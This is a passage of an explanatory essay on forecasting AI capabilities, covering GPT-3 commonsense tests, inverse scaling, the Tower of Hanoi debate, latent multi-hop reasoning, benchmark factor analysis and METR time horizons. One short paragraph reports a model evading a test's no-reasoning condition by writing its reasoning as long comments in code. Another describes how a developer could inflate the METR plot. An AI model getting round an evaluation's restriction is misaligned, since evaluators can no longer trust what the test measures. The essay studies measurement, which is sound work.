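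Turner's conversations ran through AI Dungeon, where a player can reject a reply and ask for another. Turner noted these retries, and one passage about a dog breeder driving up a mountain took six. The persona also affected the answers. When another user put one of Turner's physics questions into an imitation of an Oprah Winfrey interview with Barack Obama, GPT-3 answered that apples fall faster than oranges because bananas are flat. Someone who repeated the Hawking conversation got clearly worse answers. In August Turner added a note that the game's first reply in that mode came from GPT-2. This raises a problem for the sceptics' evidence too, since Marcus and Davis had screened their questions in the same game. If they started a new game for each question, they may have been screening on GPT-2's answers.

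### A bullet when gravity stops

One of Turner's problems has an exact answer. Someone fires a bullet straight up, there is no air resistance, and after a while gravity stops for good. If the bullet leaves the gun at speed v₀ and gravity lasts for T seconds, its upward speed at that moment is

v = v₀ − gT, where g = 9.8 m/s².

If v is positive, the bullet will keep rising forever. If v is negative, it has turned round and will come down at a steady speed, unless it has already landed.

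GPT-3 correctly answered that the bullet would escape if gravity lasted three seconds, which would take only 29 m/s off its speed. For five minutes of gravity, it again answered that the bullet would never come back, which is wrong for any ordinary gun. It changed its answer after Turner told it that it was wrong. Turner then asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall, and GPT-3 answered about two minutes. That would be right for a bullet fired at 1,176 m/s, close to the speed of a bullet from a fast modern rifle. But two questions later, GPT-3 answered that the bullet would never come back after three minutes of gravity, which contradicts its two-minute answer.

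A later commenter gave the problem to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with a starting speed of 1,500 m/s. For five minutes of gravity the correct working is

v = 1,500 − 9.8 × 300 = −1,440 m/s
height = 1,500 × 300 − ½ × 9.8 × 300² = 450,000 − 441,000 = 9,000 m

so the bullet is 9 km up, on its way down, and about six seconds from the ground. Bing got the height and the direction right but gave the speed as −14,400 m/s, ten times too fast. It had written the starting speed as 15,000 m/s by mistake. With that figure the subtraction gives +12,060 m/s, a bullet still going up, so Bing's correct conclusion did not follow from its own working. It added that the bullet would keep falling forever, although the ground was 9 km below. Someone who marks only the direction would count this as a success, and someone who reads the working would not.

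### What one answer can prove

The question about the bullet has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time. If a model that understands the problem gets it right 90% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the model understands by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. If the question had a hundred equally likely answers, one correct answer would multiply the odds by 90. Retries weaken the evidence further. A model that guesses has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer in five attempts. One commenter in the thread tried 20 times before GPT-3 answered 8 to a question about four plates with two cookies each.

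How much a failure proves depends on the prompt. If a capable model succeeds 90% of the time, as assumed above, one wrong answer multiplies the odds that the model understands by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, which is strong evidence against understanding. But if a clumsy prompt lowers a capable model's success rate to 60%, the factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the failure is almost no evidence. GPT-3's defenders relied on this point when they argued that a good answer shows the model has some ability, while a bad one may show only that the tester chose a bad prompt.

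Marcus and Davis expected this reply. They reported in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 called the mixture of juices safe when they rewrote the question as a multiple-choice exercise, though the exercise had only two options, so a guess would have been right half the time. They objected that nobody knows in advance which wording will work, so nobody can trust the answer. This is a good argument about reliability, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that GPT-3 had learned only correlations between words. It also gave forecasters little help in predicting what GPT-4 could do, since a model that succeeds with some wordings may need only a little improvement to succeed with most.

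The dispute resumed in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander re-ran six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable one and one wrong one. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that re-testing only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. The objection is reasonable, because if GPT-3 had not changed and had a 45% chance of getting each prompt right, it would still have got at least four of the six right about a quarter of the time.

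Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their examples again and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. GPT-3's success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference well within chance for 80 prompts. It also got some questions wrong that it had got right before. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus noticed that the newer model strayed off the subject less and made subtler mistakes, but their strict marking hardly reflected these changes. The original question about GPT-3 is now of historical interest, since the reasoning models of 2026 have proved open conjectures. But the re-test shows that marking a small set of prompts pass or fail, when the markers have a stake in the result, can miss a change that the markers themselves noticed.

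### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize made a controlled comparison by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the size of the model. This public contest, with a prize pool of $250,000, invited tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. For example, a larger model might do worse at finishing a proverb with an unexpected word because it has learned the usual ending better. Eleven of the more than 80 entries won prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) presented the results as evidence that flaws in the training data and objective can make models worse as they grow.

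*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) showed that most of these downward trends did not continue in larger models, so a forecaster who extended them would mostly have been wrong. It tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion weights and had used about five times as much training computation as the largest model in the contest. Scores still got worse with size on only four tasks. They rose steadily on one, and on the other six they fell and then recovered. Perhaps a mid-sized model can recall the proverb but not follow the instruction, and a large one can do both.

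Selection probably contributed to the reversals. The organisers had picked eleven tasks out of more than 80 because scores fell over a certain range of model sizes, and trends picked for being extreme tend to weaken on new data. PaLM also came from a different developer, so it differed in more than size. McKenzie and colleagues accept that scaling trends are less reliable guides to larger models than people had thought. Performance can fall as models grow, but in the prize tasks such a fall was a poor predictor of further falls.

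### The Tower of Hanoi

Other experimenters keep the model fixed and make the task longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the third peg, then moves the largest, then puts the n − 1 back on top. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1, so ten discs take 1,023 moves. Experimenters can lengthen the solution by adding discs, without changing the rules.

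*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to argue that reasoning models fail once problems become complex enough. It used puzzles instead of school mathematics because models may have seen the mathematics problems in training. Models had scored lower on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on the newer one. The paper compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, taking 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, all of them scored close to zero.

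In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at around eight discs. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple team then put the solution method into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but the collapse still came at about the same number of discs. They concluded that the models fail to develop general problem-solving skills.

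Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's main complaint was about the length of the output. At roughly ten tokens per move, a complete list of moves soon exceeds the 64,000 tokens that the Apple team allowed. Lawsen also pointed out that long answers give small errors time to accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right with probability p to the power of the number of moves:

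| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 |

The length limit matters only for puzzles with 13 or more discs. The models were already failing at eight discs, which need about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits this and suggests that the models end their answers before reaching the limit, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles above 12 discs and reported that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before the model could reach the limit.

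*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. With ten attempts at each size, the model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model had to work on the puzzle together in conversation, the results got worse from as few as four discs. The copies mostly kept to the rules but moved the same discs back and forth without making progress.

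Accumulating errors explain more of the collapse. In the 99% column of the table, success drops from 73% to 8% to almost nothing because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, while the model's accuracy per move stays the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the number of discs at ten and asked for only the first c moves, with the discs relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not help. As c increased, accuracy fell along the curve that small random errors would produce. Such errors would also explain why including the solution method in the prompt didn't help, since a model that knows the method can still make mistakes when applying it.

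Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes chance from the choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at eight discs. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. That rules out random token choice as the main cause, but the network can also make small errors in its internal calculations. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. This is harder to explain by such errors, because a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. *LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could help to identify the cause. The model receives the strategy and the current position, makes one move and writes down the new position, so an experimenter can tell a wrongly chosen move from a wrongly recorded one.

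Which of the two explanations is right matters a lot for forecasting. If small errors set the limit, it rises whenever models make fewer of them, though slowly when counted in discs. A model with 99% accuracy per move has an even chance of getting through 69 moves without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of getting through 693. That tenfold gain adds only about three discs, so it would look like a small improvement on a chart of scores by number of discs.

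The models tested by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did worst on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs, the puzzle takes 11 moves, and the models failed after about four correct ones. The first version of the paper also included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which Lawsen pointed out have no solution. The Apple team removed those cases and replied that the models had mostly failed earlier anyway. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves, but had trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The Apple team suspects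 that its models did badly because River Crossing solutions are rare on the web, and advises against comparing difficulty between puzzles.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though with too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team rejects such tests because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data, so a model could recall one without solving the puzzle. That is a fair reason to forbid programs in an experiment on reasoning, but it doesn't justify expecting the failure in practice, where a user who wants 32,767 correct moves will let the model write a program.

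Models still collapsed in the spring of 2026, but at a different level of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer group of models on increasingly difficult puzzles. At its fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely. On puzzles about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level and none passed the fifth. These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results don't show where current models fail. They fit the expectation that longer exact procedures are harder for any given model, while the length at which it fails changes from one generation to the next.

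### When longer reasoning hurts

Long chains of thought may also introduce errors. A model that continues reasoning after finding the answer has more chances to abandon it or to pick up an irrelevant detail. In the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution to an easy puzzle early and then explored wrong ones. Comparing long chains with short ones would exaggerate the effect, because models write more on hard questions. A fair test has to compare different lengths of reasoning on the same questions.

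*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a July 2025 study from Anthropic, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse. Existing tests hardly showed the effect, with accuracy staying high on standard arithmetic and declining little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The researchers therefore built five main tasks to bring out the problem and added 15 safety-related ones from earlier work. They counted a trend as real only if accuracy changed by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

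Because the team searched for failures, the study shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. It also tested models from 2025, and more reasoning often still helps, as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The more useful finding for a forecaster may be that failures from one kind of scaling did not carry over to the other. The old prize tasks had troubled larger models, but they were not the ones that troubled models with longer chains of thought.

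### Answers without written steps

The theory of fixed depth predicts that models will have trouble immediately answering questions that require several dependent steps. Experimenters test this with questions that chain facts together, such as "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" This takes two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. It is hard to be sure that the model takes both, because it may have learned the final answer directly if the two facts often appear together in the training data.

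*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The success with mixed pairs suggests that facts learned in a short extra round of training are harder to use than those learned from the start, and that the failure is not a basic limit.

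The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt went back to real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* chains together things like atomic numbers, ages at death, Nobel and Oscar winners and the order in which US states joined the union. Greenblatt chose combinations that were unlikely to occur together in any text, and arranged for the most common answer to each type of question to be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right and 3.9% of three-hop questions. Newer models did much better, especially when Greenblatt added filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer:

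| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is still a small chance that some reasoning was hidden.

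The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the network more positions for computation before the answer. In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help their models, so the ability to benefit from filler seems to be newer. One reader suspected that the models were only responding to an instruction that promised extra space to think. Greenblatt tried other descriptions of the filler with Claude Opus 4.5, and the wording made almost no difference.

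In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt also put tables of the necessary facts into the prompt and repeated them. Opus 4.5 then answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model could therefore follow a chain in a single pass, and the harder part was recalling each fact from its weights at the right moment. Models were also better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain with the same number of facts. The theory would suggest this, since a network can look up separate facts at the same time but has to take the links of a chain in order.

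In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao expected that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. He opened a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether a model could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Gao also posed a harder question, which asked for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

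Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong on both counts. The original questions were probably not meant to allow solved examples in the prompt, which Greenblatt had used to keep Gemini from reasoning. But on the harder question, starting the answer differently also kept Gemini from reasoning, and it still succeeded with fairly minimal prompts. The chosen example was easier than most, though, since Gemini 3 Pro got only 36% of a larger set of similar questions right. Gao had correctly identified something models find hard but overestimated how long it would stay hard.

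*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used METR's method to convert accuracy on math problems into a time horizon. Without written steps, Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, and this horizon had been doubling every nine months. If the trend held, it would reach almost nine minutes by December 2026. The problems were easy, and Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would need, without timing any people. The doubling rate is therefore probably more trustworthy than the number of minutes.

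Experiments of this kind also depend on the model having nowhere to write out its reasoning. When one tester switched off Opus 4.5's reasoning for the FrontierMath benchmark but left it a tool for running Python code, the model's score hardly fell. It was using long comments in the code as a chain of thought, printing something trivial and then starting again.

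## Comparisons across many models and tasks

A puzzle that one model can't solve may be easy for the next, so experiments on single models can't show which kinds of reasoning are hard for language models in general. Researchers also compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks. If scores on different kinds of tasks rise together, a forecaster mainly needs to know how good the next model will be overall; otherwise, each kind of task needs its own forecast.

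Models' scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together. Epoch AI measured this across 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

### Extracting a common factor

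Principal component analysis estimates how much of a table of scores comes down to a single number per model. Here are the percentage scores of four invented models on four invented tests:

| Model | Science | Mathematics | Office work | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 32 | 15 | 25 |
| B | 46 | 36 | 43 | 53 |
| C | 62 | 52 | 59 | 69 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 63 | 73 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 45 | 55 |

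Subtracting each test's average leaves only the differences between models. Model A's row becomes −18, −18, −30, −30, and model D's becomes +30, +30, +18, +18. The analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. Variation here is the sum of all the squared differences, 5,696. In this table the best weights are equal, so the first component is each model's average difference: −24, −8, +8 and +24. Replacing every entry with its row's average gives squares that add up to 5,120, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variation.

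The other 10% also has a pattern. Models A and D do 6 points better in science and mathematics than their averages predict and 6 points worse in office work and programming, while B and C do the reverse. A second component, with positive weights for science and mathematics and negative weights for the other two, captures this exactly.

The second component is small, but a forecaster who ignored it could make large errors. Science and office work scores have a correlation of 0.80 in this table, yet the science score rises 28 points from model C to model D while the office work score rises only 4.

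### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method in 2025 to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. Among the twelve benchmarks that carried most of the weight, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. A model that did well on one of these benchmarks tended to do well on the rest.

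To see whether the other components meant anything, Epoch AI compared them with the components of random data of the same shape. Only the second came close to standing out, and it was borderline. Its largest weights were these:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operate a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | operate a computer | +0.35 |
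| Factorio Learning Environment | build factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | answer questions about pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The analyst first interpreted this component as skill at acting over many steps combined with a weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who saw the same list said, "it's Claude." The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

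Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce a strong first component. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but their scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Epoch AI considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

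If no developer is working on a task, models should still improve at it in the deep world but stall in the contingent one. Epoch AI proposes testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, but notes that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they haven't seen its training data. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to such a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on them, despite its skill at mathematics, seems to support the contingent world, although the score was partly due to the harness. GPT-6 Astra's later success is consistent with both worlds, because OpenAI may or may not have worked on such games in between.

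The common factor may also be weaker than it appears, for two statistical reasons. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering many years of models show higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Predicting what the next model will fail at depends on smaller differences, between models released a few months apart. The component analysis also had many gaps, because few models have scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more uniform than they are.

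### From one ability number to many scores

If one number describes a model's general capability fairly well, it should predict the model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where k sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Real benchmarks need small corrections, since guessing gets 25% on questions with four options and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

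The steepness matters a lot for forecasts. If a model's capability goes from one unit below a benchmark's difficulty to one unit above, its score rises from 27% to 73% with k = 1, but from 5% to 95% with k = 3. Epoch AI notes that a steep curve suggests a benchmark will saturate quickly. A very low score may therefore mean that models are far from mastering a task, or only that the curve is steep and they haven't yet reached the part where scores rise. It's impossible to tell which from early results alone, because scores are near zero in both cases.

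The units of such an index have no fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index can rank models, but it can't show that one gain in ability was twice as large as another, because the sizes of the gaps come from the statistical assumptions.

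### Rating what a single question demands

A forecaster can't tell from a benchmark's average difficulty which of its questions a model will miss. Word counts didn't identify the hard medical questions described earlier. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), rates the demands of each question instead.

The method uses 18 written rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on it, lists abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, identifying relevant information, modelling other minds and knowing what one doesn't know, along with several kinds of knowledge. In *Scales++*, GPT-4o reads each question with a rubric and assigns a level from 0 to 5. The question about typing the numbers from 1 to 500 might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for knowledge of natural science, while a question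 about the stability of an unfamiliar molecule might get a 1 for quantitative reasoning and a 5 for knowledge of natural science.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly at level 1 in quantitative reasoning, 82% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 18% at level 4 and 5% at level 5, its ability on that scale is 3. Its abilities on all the scales make up its profile, which might show strong logic and weak spatial reasoning where an overall average would show only a middling score. However, a question that demands a lot on one scale often demands a lot on others, so each ability score depends on which questions are used to calculate it.

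Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor, which they call an assessor, to estimate from the ratings whether a given model would answer a question correctly. It did better than predictors that used the text of the questions, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. Forecasters care most about new tasks, so this is some of the best evidence that people can identify difficulty beforehand. But the assessor still requires test results from the model being assessed, so forecasting how next year's model will do also requires guessing its profile. A rater that can't solve a research problem may also misjudge what the problem demands.

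### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Some of the same researchers had reported in *Nature* in 2024 that how hard people find a task doesn't reliably predict where models make errors. Models did worse on average as tasks got harder for people, but people couldn't simply trust the answers even on the easiest tasks. Newer models also gave wrong answers in many cases where older ones had avoided the question. The models in that study are now several generations old.

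Later results suggest that the link between human difficulty and model difficulty can weaken as models improve. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the time people need for each GPQA Diamond question seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo, which did poorly on the test, but hardly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well. The test is small and covers a narrow range of times, so this is only suggestive. One possible reason is that a strong model's few remaining errors come from unusual or faulty questions rather than long ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the Dutch word puzzles described earlier also suggest this.

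None of these studies repeats the 2024 design on the leading models of late 2026. Doing so would be useful because people who rely on a model for easy work need to know whether it still makes mistakes on that work.

### Fitting a time horizon

METR replaces the many demand scales with one number, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), introduced the time horizon because benchmark scores reveal little about what a model can do in practice, while most people have some idea of what an hour's work is.

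For each task, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For each model, it then fits a curve in which the chance of success p falls with the task's length t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ t = α ÷ β. On METR's tasks β averaged about 0.6, which means that each doubling divides the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a horizon of two hours would then do as follows:

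| Task length | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The same model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes, so a model with a two-hour horizon is far from reliable on two-hour tasks. The two hours refer to how long the task takes people, and METR says that models usually finish several times faster. Those people are also new to the task, and an employee who already knows the project would often need less time.

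The curve treats a model's repeated attempts at a task as independent, but their outcomes are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

The two statisticians also tested the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they fitted flexible curves that did not require a constant increase. To guard against fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, scoring the predictions with the Brier score, the log score and two related rules. The flexible curves predicted better than the constant-increase model on all four measures. Difficulty rose fairly steadily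 with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose.

Because of that flat stretch, a model whose time horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, and they found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole set of software tasks.

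### Firm trends and uncertain levels

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler did not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look too short, which could also distort the doubling time.

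*WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's approach to the machine-learning tasks of the WeirdML benchmark and found that time horizons doubled every 4.8 months, a rate similar to METR's. But the horizons themselves were very different from METR's. GPT-5's was 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure, and GPT-4's was 24 minutes.

The small number of long tasks adds to the uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* objected that the horizons of the leading models of 2025 rose through the range from one to four hours, where METR's original set had only 14 tasks. A developer who trained on similar tasks could raise a model's horizon without making it much better at other work. METR (2026) enlarged the set in January from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time for horizons stayed at 196 days.

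An error in the level of the horizon has a limited effect on a forecast. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach any given length by about five months. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every year of the forecast.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's original tasks came almost entirely from software and research. In 2025, it used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons for other kinds of work. For most of these benchmarks, only each model's overall percentage score was available, so METR assumed that the curve relating success rate to task length had its usual steepness and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

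| Kind of task | Horizon of leading models in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured by a separate method | doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful figure | – |

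The human times behind this table are rough. For competition mathematics, METR worked out how long test-takers should spend on each question of a three-hour exam. The times for the MATH benchmark are based on work by researcher Thomas Kwa, who built a small app and solved problems himself. METR warns that individual results are noisy, but it found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

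The same generation of models that could solve mathematics problems that take people an hour often failed at short computer tasks. Epoch AI describes OSWorld, a benchmark of simple desktop tasks, on which people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time succeeded on a little over 40%. Poor tools may explain some of the gap, since OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models were also weak on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text.

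The length of a video hardly predicted how difficult questions about it were. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a credible estimate. To test whether long videos just contained more irrelevant material, METR ran a small model on 3,000 questions with notes on which parts of the video mattered. The length of those parts made no clear difference either.

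METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps. A question may depend on two moments whether the film lasts five minutes or fifty. In programming, longer tasks usually contain more steps that can go wrong, as in the Tower of Hanoi. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if every step carried the same risk, the chance of success would halve each time the task grew by the length of the model's horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete about 6% of eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's curve gives 23%.

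On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, another plausible measure of its size, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time seems to predict success well in software, where METR developed the measure, but forecasters shouldn't assume that it does so elsewhere.

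### The measurements of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the leading models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Revisiting a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needed harder tasks to learn much about newer models.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported results on a new set of tasks in November. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR had originally found for 2019 to 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the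 skilled people METR had tested.

METR also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results don't show that progress has stopped.

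The 27-hour figure also depends on whether the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond the range where Nguyen and Fithian checked it, and they see no reason why it has to. It could flatten again, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and horizons would then grow quickly while ability rose slowly. If it steepened, horizons would grow slowly even though models were improving fast.

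### Gaps within a shared trend

Models can improve at the same rate on two kinds of task and still be much better at one than the other. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the weaker skill reaches the stronger one's present level in a little under two years, which is roughly the lag METR estimated for operating computers. Throughout that time, scores on the two skills rise together and are highly correlated. A sceptic who lists things models can't do and an optimist who says scores are rising on every task can therefore both be correct, based on the same measurements.

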